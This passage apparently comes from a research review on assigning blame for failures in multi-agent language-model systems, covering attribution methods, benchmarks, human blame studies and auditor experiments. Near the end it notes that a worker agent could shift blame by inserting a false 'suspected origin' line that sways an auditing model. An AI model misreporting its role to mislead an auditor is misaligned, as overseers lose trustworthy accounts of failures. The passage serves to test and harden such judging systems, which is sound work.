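For the deleted file, the backward search would probably flag all three steps. The last stage should trace the wrong name to the orchestrator, which received "notes_old.txt" from the user but wrote "notes.txt". The worker's error is inherited, because it used the name it was given.

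The last stage also has a rule for assigning responsibility when agents are stuck in a loop of trying and failing. The *planner*, usually the orchestrator, is responsible if it keeps giving essentially the same command after repeated signs of failure. The *executor*, which carries out the commands, is responsible if the planner changes its approach sensibly and the executor still fails.

Wang and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, the planner is at fault. A web agent reports that version 1 of something is out of date and links to version 2, but the planner keeps telling it to look into version 1, and it eventually gives a wrong answer based on that version. In the second, the fault lies with the executor, a web agent. The planner asks for a 24-hour self-service printing shop in a particular area, but the web agent ignores "self-service" and suggests an unsuitable place. The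 planner points out the omission and repeats its requirements, and the web agent makes a similar mistake.

The second example doesn't fit the rule very well, because the planner mostly repeated itself there too. The difference seems to be that the second planner's instruction was right all along, whereas the first planner had already learned that its instruction was wrong. Repetition alone is weak evidence of fault. An orchestrator may reasonably repeat a command after a website times out, and one that tries five different bad commands is still giving bad commands. The first planner, like the lieutenant who repeated his order after the sergeant's warning, is at fault because of what it had already been told.

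The rule for loops also doesn't cover an orchestrator that gives a bad order only once. CHIEF has to catch such an order by tracing the information, as with the file name.

Another instruction in CHIEF's final prompt is to break ties by choosing the step that first made recovery difficult or impossible, rather than the earliest deviation. If the worker had deleted notes.txt permanently, this rule would favour the worker's step, even though the file name traces back to the orchestrator. The model is also instructed to find the true origin of the error, which should favour the orchestrator's step, but it could weigh the two instructions differently from one log to the next.

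### Following the error through the log

Liao and colleagues argue that a method that picks out suspicious steps before tracing how the error spread may produce an incomplete path or mistake a consequence for the cause. Their method, EMFA, therefore traces the spread first.

EMFA first works out, from the user's request alone, what success would look like. It then finds the step where the failure became visible, normally the final answer, and works backwards through every piece of information that fed into it. Next it goes forwards along the same path and marks where an error entered and where agents passed it on, changed it or corrected it. It looks for loops separately, because agents can go round in circles without passing on any false information.

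The path and the loops can each yield up to two suspect steps. The model evaluates whether the smallest possible correction to each step would have prevented the failure.

In the deleted-file log, the wrong name enters at step 1 and the worker passes it on at step 2. EMFA normally treats a later step as only passing on the error, unless that step adds a new error, substantially changes the old one or makes an important decision about how the task proceeds. Approving the deletion seems to be such a decision, so the checker would probably be a suspect along with the orchestrator. EMFA should trace the failure to the orchestrator, because it looks for the earliest decisive error.

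Liao and colleagues also include explicit checks to distinguish a plan's author from its executor. When there is a loop, EMFA searches for the earliest step that started or sustained the repetition, then checks whether the instruction was ambiguous or wrong, or whether the executor failed to follow a valid one. This is a better test than whether the planner changed its command, and it would give the expected answer in both of Wang and colleagues' examples.

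EMFA only predicts what would happen in the corrected run. Chen and colleagues tested a method that carries out part of that run: it restarts the system at a suspicious step, changes that step's input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and observes the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% but hardly changed how often the method identified the right agent. Three steps would be enough to show whether the worker deletes the right file when given the right name, but often too few to show whether a different plan would have worked.

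*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines the point at which one agent uses another's information. In one of its examples, the task was to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent read the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that mistake reached the final answer. A link between the two steps shows only that information passed from one to the other, so BLADE also checks whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error.

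One of the errors BLADE looks for is accepting information without verifying it. That could count against the worker that deleted notes.txt, although the worker had nothing to check the file name against. BLADE treats such findings as evidence, and its final judgment can still pick any step in the log.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and a successor benchmark, without giving it the correct answers. It found the decisive step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a single prompt to the same model did. Links between steps alone didn't reliably help. Adding the findings about how agents used the information raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in each of the four groups of logs where they measured this.

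### Do these methods blame whoever is nearest the damage?

These methods may simply blame the agent whose step shows the damage, as the last-actor rule does. Wang and colleagues say that ECHO, an earlier method, often mistakes visible symptoms for hidden causes, but they don't count the cases.

Some results suggest that an attribution method may pick out late symptoms of a mistake instead of the mistake itself. In Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One logs, the method found the decisive step in 8% of cases when that step came early, 19% when it came in the middle and 52% when it came late. Decisive mistakes in that system often come early, when the orchestrator plans the task and assigns the work.

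But the same pattern would appear if late mistakes were just easier to see, which is how Chen and colleagues explain it. A failed command or a contradiction between two websites leaves a clear trace, while a bad plan may look reasonable until much later. Accuracy was about the same throughout the logs from CaptainAgent and from SWE-Agent, a programming agent.

CHIEF's results give some indirect support for the suspicion. It found the right step in 52% of the CaptainAgent logs with its last stage, which separates causes from consequences, and in 34% without it. One would expect this improvement if many of the wrong answers had been consequences of earlier mistakes, though the stage may also have helped in other ways.

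On the CaptainAgent logs, the single prompt found 13.5% of the decisive steps (17 of 126), while random guessing would find 19.1% (about 24). A gap of that size could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the prompt systematically picks the wrong steps.

Only Chen and colleagues come close to reporting separate figures for orchestrators and workers. They report an accuracy of 38% for the orchestrator in Magentic-One, and of 53% for data-processing agents and 22% for web agents in CaptainAgent. The orchestrator and worker figures come from different systems, so they don't show whether orchestrators are harder to identify than the workers they direct. The paper also calls 53% high, although the method's overall accuracy on the CaptainAgent logs is 67%, so the breakdown may rest on a different calculation.

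Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a method detects failures caused by orchestrators and planners. In TraceElephant, these agents cause 18 to 29% of the failures, so a method that never identified them as the cause, but got every other failure right, would still name the right agent 71 to 82% of the time.

To establish a bias, researchers would have to publish which agents a method wrongly blames, as well as how often it is right. Suppose a method is tested on 100 failures caused by orchestrators and 100 caused by workers. If it blames a worker for 60 of the orchestrators' failures and an orchestrator for 60 of the workers', it is inaccurate but unbiased. If the second number is only 10, it is biased against workers. Chen, Wang, Qiao and their colleagues don't give such a count. Their results show low accuracy in finding the mistaken step, especially for early mistakes in Magentic-One,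 but a bias towards blaming the agent nearest the damage remains plausible but unproven.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Some of the supposed errors may be reasonable answers that the benchmark doesn't accept. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reports a test in which three experts independently read the same 289 logs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

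The experts sometimes disagreed because they would have done the task differently. For example, an analyst who expected the agents to search the web first would consider starting with code a fault, while another would find it acceptable.

The MP-Bench benchmark keeps all these answers and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. For the deleted file, one expert might mark only the orchestrator, another the orchestrator and the checker, and a third the checker and the worker. The orchestrator and the checker would tie with two marks each, ahead of the worker with one. But if only one of three experts marks a step, that doesn't make the step one-third at fault, because the other two may have good reasons to think it was fine.

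In and colleagues tested language models by running each one three times on every log and ranking the steps by how often the model named them as faulty. They scored the match with the experts' ranking from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent logs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combinations of models from different companies generally scored even higher, apparently because the models detect different faults.

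The paper concludes that the models were capable enough and that earlier scores were low because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. MP-Bench changed the scoring as well as the accepted answers, and a ranking can earn partial credit where a single guess would be wrong. A score of 0.44 is also low enough that the models could still be making many real mistakes in the longer logs.

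How much the experts disagree also depends on their task. MP-Bench deliberately gave its experts no guidance on what a correct run should look like and let them mark as many steps as they liked. TraceElephant's three annotators had to apply a stated rule and choose one agent and one step. Before discussing any cases, they agreed much more than MP-Bench's experts did, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison is rough because the logs differ, but a stated rule probably removes much of the disagreement. Agreement doesn't show that the rule is right, however. All three annotators could blame the checker for the deleted file even though the orchestrator had given the wrong name.

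## Testing a judging agent before relying on it

Before anyone lets a judging agent decide whom to repair or punish, they should test it on cases where people already agree on the answer. Mao and Gratch did this with 27 staff and graduate students at the University of Southern California. Each participant read four firing-squad stories in random order and chose who deserved blame from a list of answers such as "the commanding officer" and "everybody".

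The first story is Chockler and Halpern's squad of ten marksmen, who have no commander and don't know who has the live bullets. In the second, a commander orders them to shoot, and he doesn't know who has the bullets either. In the third, they refuse at first but shoot when he insists. In the fourth, he gives the order but each marksman chooses between live bullets and blanks.

| Story | Most common answer | Last-actor rule | Top-authority rule | Chockler and Halpern's model | Mao and Gratch's algorithm |
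|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commander | All marksmen | Marksman with live bullets | No answer | All marksmen | All marksmen |
| Commander orders | Commander | Marksman with live bullets | Commander | Commander and all marksmen | Commander |
| Commander insists after a refusal | Commander | Marksman with live bullets | Commander | Commander and all marksmen | Commander |
| Marksmen choose their bullets | Marksmen with live bullets, with or without the commander | Marksmen with live bullets | Commander | Depends on the context | Marksmen with live bullets |

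The last-actor rule matched only the fourth story, and only partly, because the sample was too small to distinguish the rule's answer from blaming the commander as well. The top-authority rule matched the second and third stories. Mao and Gratch's algorithm matched the first three and, like the last-actor rule, partly matched the fourth.

In the first story, 19 of the 27 people blamed all ten marksmen (70%, with a margin of error of about 17 points), 3 blamed only the one with live bullets and 5 blamed nobody. A larger share blamed the commander in the third story than in the second, which suggests that the marksmen's refusal counted in their favour.

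The test's format put Chockler and Halpern's model at a disadvantage. In the second and third stories, the model assigns the commander a degree of blame of 1 and each marksman 1/10, but the answer sheet had room only for names, not amounts. Mao and Gratch therefore recorded its answer as "commander and all marksmen" and marked it wrong.

The test was also easy for the paper's own algorithm. A much simpler program, with no rules about what people said or intended, would have done just as well by blaming the whole squad if there was no commander, the marksmen with live bullets if they chose the bullets themselves, and the commander otherwise.

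Another limitation is that the 27 people came from one university. Each of them judged four versions of the same story, so they could easily notice what had changed. Mao and Gratch also wrote the three new versions to vary the factors in their model, and then tested the model themselves. The results are good evidence that the simple rules fail, but weaker evidence of how the algorithm would do on somebody else's stories.

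### Checking the steps as well as the verdict

In a separate study, 48 people read the stories about the company chairman and his vice president. Twelve read all four and the rest read two each, so each story had 30 readers. They assigned blame and answered 17 questions about the judgments that lead to it, such as whether the chairman knew about the harm and whether he had coerced the vice president. They also marked the lines they had relied on.

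The algorithm's answer was the majority's answer to all 17 questions. Adding up the individual answers, people agreed with it about 87% of the time. That figure needs a correction, because two judges who answer at random will also agree quite often. *Kappa* makes the correction:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the share of questions on which two judges agree, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two judges agree on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If each says "yes" half the time, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If each says "no" 80% of the time, they would agree by chance 68% of the time, and kappa falls to about 0.69.

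Mao and Gratch calculated kappa between the algorithm and each participant. The average was 0.732, which is substantial agreement (0.6 to 0.8) on the scale they used.

To check the evidence, they compared the lines each rule uses with the lines people had marked. A rule's accuracy is the share of lines that the rule and the people both used or both ignored, and it averaged 0.85. This is less impressive than the kappa because it isn't corrected for chance. If a person marked one line in a six-line story, a rule that used no evidence would still score 5/6, or 0.83.

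The accuracies ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, and several of the lowest were for rules that matter most for orders. The rule that side effects aren't intended (C8) scored 0.70. The rules for what a commander coerces when his subordinate has a choice (C16 and C17) scored 0.71 and 0.75. People often skipped the line that explained what each option would do, although the rules need it. They also used background knowledge. Many thought the vice president wanted higher profits because that was her job, so 9 of 30 said nobody had coerced her into pursuing them.

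A program can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so its steps are worth checking. In the fourth firing-squad story, the last-actor rule blames the marksmen with live bullets because they fired those bullets, while Mao and Gratch's algorithm blames them because they could have loaded blanks. If the commander had loaded the rifles, the algorithm would blame him, but the last-actor rule would still blame the marksmen. Someone who saw only the verdict on the original story couldn't predict which program would judge the new one correctly.

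### Language models as judges

Many developers will use a language model as the judging agent instead of writing rules. Yu and colleagues tested 32 language models on 7,639 questions about stories, in English and Chinese. Some of the stories were variations on scenarios from attribution research, such as the artillery strike on the abandoned building. Others were rewritten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask who was in the wrong.

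Two social psychologists independently rated each character's responsibility and blame on the four levels from "no" to "high". They agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions, with an average kappa of 0.826. The researchers dropped the questions on which the two disagreed, so the models may have faced easier questions than a real judging agent would.

In each language, 72 stories involved a three-person chain of command. Each was about a company, a shooting that injured a pedestrian, or a military strike. The characters' roles fixed whether they acted deliberately, acted freely and had a duty to prevent harm. The stories differed in whether each character could foresee the harm and could have prevented it. The table compares these stories with ordinary ones, in which no character was responsible for another.

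| Judge | Responsibility, ordinary stories | Responsibility, command stories | Blame, ordinary stories | Blame, command stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 51.8% | 48.0% | 61.5% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.9% | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.7% | 41.4% | 54.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 53.7% | 50.7% | 46.0% | 44.7% |
| Always the most common answer | 34.9% | 34.5% | 26.0% | 32.2% |
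| Rule inspired by Mao and Gratch | 35.3% | 17.3% | 46.4% | 50.0% |

Of the 32 models, Grok-4.3 had the best overall accuracy, at 58.0%, and the best accuracy on blame in command stories. GPT-oss-120B was the most accurate on responsibility in those stories, but still got about half the questions wrong. The 32 did not include the largest commercial models of 2026, which might do better.

An exact match is a strict standard, since "medium" counts as wrong when the psychologists said "high". Yu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the models put the characters in the right order, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For responsibility, Grok-4.3 scored 0.665 on ordinary stories but only 0.320 on command stories, where no model did noticeably better. For blame, it scored about 0.65 on command stories. So the better models rank the characters in a chain of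 command fairly well by blame but poorly by responsibility.

The rule inspired by Mao and Gratch did worse on responsibility than a program that always gives the most common answer, even though it was given the facts about knowledge and control. Unlike their full algorithm, it judges each person from five yes-or-no facts and doesn't follow orders up the chain. It lowers responsibility for anyone who didn't act freely. Perhaps the psychologists saw an order as a reason for less blame but not for less responsibility, which would also explain why the rule did much better on blame.

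The choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over all the models, it was 40.5% when they answered directly and 43.1% when they reasoned step by step. Listing the five factors in the prompt gave 41.9%, and asking the models to review their first answer gave 40.3%.

The researchers also examined the steps by looking inside five small open models. They trained a simple classifier to detect each factor in a model's internal activity, then altered that activity and observed whether the verdict changed as attribution theory predicts. Intention and the duty to prevent harm had the most consistent effects, and control over the outcome had the fewest. But in the command stories, intention and duty are fixed, and control is one of the two things that vary. This may partly explain why these stories are hard for models, though the five models were much smaller than the ones that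 scored best.

Yu and colleagues don't report which characters the models blamed too much, so the published results, like those for the failure-attribution methods, don't show whether the models lean towards blaming the soldier or the general.

### When the judge repeats an accusation

Agents can wrongly blame the start of a chain as well as the end. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six companies, each with its own agent that completed a step and filed a report. A fault entered at one of the first five steps, equally often at each. When the fault was a missing record, agents running GPT-4.1 Mini named the first step as its origin in 95% of cases, wherever the record had gone missing.

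The first company didn't command anyone, but the first entry in a log of orders is usually the orchestrator's instruction. A judging agent with the same habit of naming the first step would therefore blame the orchestrator for nearly everything, and it would do very well on a test in which orchestrators caused most of the failures. Because Arslan spread the faults evenly, always naming the first step would be right only 20% of the time.

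A second model, the auditor, then read the six reports and decided where the fault had entered. Each agent that raised an alarm had included a line giving the fault's "suspected origin". Arslan ran the auditor with and without these lines.

| Agents writing the reports | Did any of them name the true origin? | Auditor's accuracy with the line | Auditor's accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
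| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

When every agent was wrong, the auditor almost always repeated one of their mistakes. It could find the origin, though, since it was right in 60.3% of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases when it read the original documents instead.

Removing the line can also hurt the auditor, because the agents are sometimes right. By these figures, the line does more harm than good once all the agents miss the true origin in more than about a quarter of cases. With GPT-4.1 Mini, they all missed it in 59.5% of cases. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they all missed it in about 27%, close to the break-even point, and removing the line hardly changed the auditor's overall accuracy.

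More capable auditors had the same problem. Removing a wrong suggestion raised the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by 8.5 to 39 points. The gain was even larger in a simulated software-delivery chain, where removing correct suggestions did not clearly lower accuracy.

The auditor was also poor at dismissing false alarms. It named nobody in 7,996 runs where nothing was wrong and every agent stayed silent. But when nothing was wrong and an agent raised an alarm, the auditor accused an innocent company in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases and 62.6% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 cases.

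These results all come from simulated records. Arslan thought of removing the line only after seeing the first results, though he fixed the plans for the GPT-5, Sonnet 5 and software tests in advance. None of the agents was trying to deceive the auditor, but if an honest mistake in one line can sway a judging agent this much, a worker could probably shift blame by writing "suspected origin: orchestrator" in its own report.

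### Changing one fact at a time

Arslan's data also show how a test designer could mistake the effect of a fault's position for agents protecting themselves. When each step belonged to a different company, GPT-4.1 Mini agents found the origin in 6.1% of cases if the fault began at their own company and 37.2% if it began elsewhere. But accuracy varied just as widely with the fault's position when a single company owned all six steps, so the position explained the gap.

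Pairs of cases that differ in only one fact avoid this kind of confusion. A small set for orders could start from this story:

An orchestrator with authority over a worker tells it, "Delete the March folder." The worker replies "OK" and deletes it. Both had a note in their input saying the folder held the only copy of some customers' invoices, which are now lost.

| What changes | What should happen to the scores | Answer that exposes a faulty rule |
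|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator asks, "Could you delete the March folder?" | Nothing | Blame moves to the worker: the program judges grammar and ignores rank |
| Another worker, with no authority, gives the instruction | The deleting worker's blame rises | No change: the program ignores authority |
| The worker first says, "I'd rather not," and the orchestrator repeats the order | The worker's blame falls somewhat | The worker gets none in either version: the program treats any "OK" as proof of coercion |
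| The note arrives after the deletion | Both scores fall sharply | No change: the program looks only at causes |
| Two more agents pass the order down word for word | The orchestrator's blame stays the same | It falls from a half to a quarter: the program divides a fixed total equally |
| The folder holds a virus, both agents know it, and deleting it prevents a breakdown | Credit replaces blame | Somebody still gets blamed: the program assumes there is a culprit |

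The worker has to object without giving a reason, for example by saying "I'd rather not." If the worker said, "That's the only copy," it would also remind the orchestrator of the harm, and nobody could tell whether the objection or the reminder had changed the verdict.

A separate pair of cases tests whether the judging agent considers if the worker had a choice. In both versions, the orchestrator says, "Free up 10 gigabytes," and the worker deletes the March folder. In the first, that folder is the only thing the worker has permission to delete. In the second, it could have deleted temporary files instead. The worker should get more of the blame in the second version, but the orchestrator should keep some because it knew about the invoices and didn't rule out deleting the folder. The last-actor rule puts all the blame on the worker in both versions, and the top-authority rule puts it all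 on the orchestrator. A program that takes the worker's options from a general plan, without checking permissions, will also give the same answer for both versions.

The four-agent chain can also test whether a judging agent tends to blame the same position every time. Suppose the user asked for the April folder and one agent wrote "March" by mistake. The set should include four versions, each with a different agent making that mistake, and a fifth in which no agent does. A program that always blames the same position, whether the orchestrator, the last worker or that worker's immediate superior, will be right in only one of the four faulty versions.

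The question put to a judging agent should allow the answer "nobody". In an early run, Arslan told the auditor in the prompt that a fault had occurred when none had. When every agent was silent, the auditor agreed in 62.3% of cases for one set of reports and 83.3% for the other. Both rates fell to zero when the prompt allowed for no fault.

The correct answer in the virus case depends on what the judging agent is for. A designer who wants one standard for praise and blame should expect the orchestrator to get as much credit for a good outcome as it would get blame for a bad one. One who wants the program to judge as people do might expect more of the credit to go to the worker. The designer has to choose before running the test, or either answer can pass as correct. Yu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't test how credit is assigned, because all its outcomes are bad.

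### Scoring shared blame

Each agent should get its own blame score, from 0 (none) to 3 (high), and a panel of people should set the reference scores beforehand. Suppose the panel gives the orchestrator 3 and the worker 1 for the original story, and three programs then judge the same story.

| Program | Orchestrator | Worker | Exact matches | Order of blame | Tilt towards the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
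| A | 2 | 0 | 0 of 2 | Right | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 of 2 | Tied | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 of 2 | Reversed | 4 |

The *tilt* is how much the program overrates the worker's blame minus how much it overrates the orchestrator's. For program C, that is (3 − 1) − (1 − 3) = 4. A negative tilt means the program leans towards blaming the orchestrator. B has the most exact matches. A has no more than C, even though A is only too lenient, while C gives the worker the orchestrator's share of the blame and the orchestrator the worker's.

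Averaged over cases with the fault in different places, the tilt would show whether a program favours one end of the chain.

If the panel disagrees about a case, it's better to keep the case and accept any score within the panel's range than to drop it. People often disagree about real disputes, and a program that gives an extreme score where the panel split between 1 and 2 is overconfident.

Each fact needs more than one pair, because a program could get a single pair right by luck. With 20 retellings of each pair, using different settings and names, a program whose scores moved up or down at random would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. The retellings should be new, because Mao and Gratch's stories have been public since 2012 and a language model may have been trained on them and their answers.

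For each case, the program should also report who had authority, what each agent knew and what else the worker could have done, and cite the log lines that support its answers. If it gives the right verdict on the 10-gigabyte pair but reports that in both versions the worker had permission to delete the temporary files, the tester should mark that pair as failed.

Developers should run some cases three times: once with a line in the worker's report that blames the orchestrator, once with a line that blames the worker, and once with neither. The judging agent shouldn't accept the line when the rest of the log contradicts it. Developers should repeat the whole test whenever they change the model or the log format, since removing a single line changed Arslan's results by as much as 61 points.
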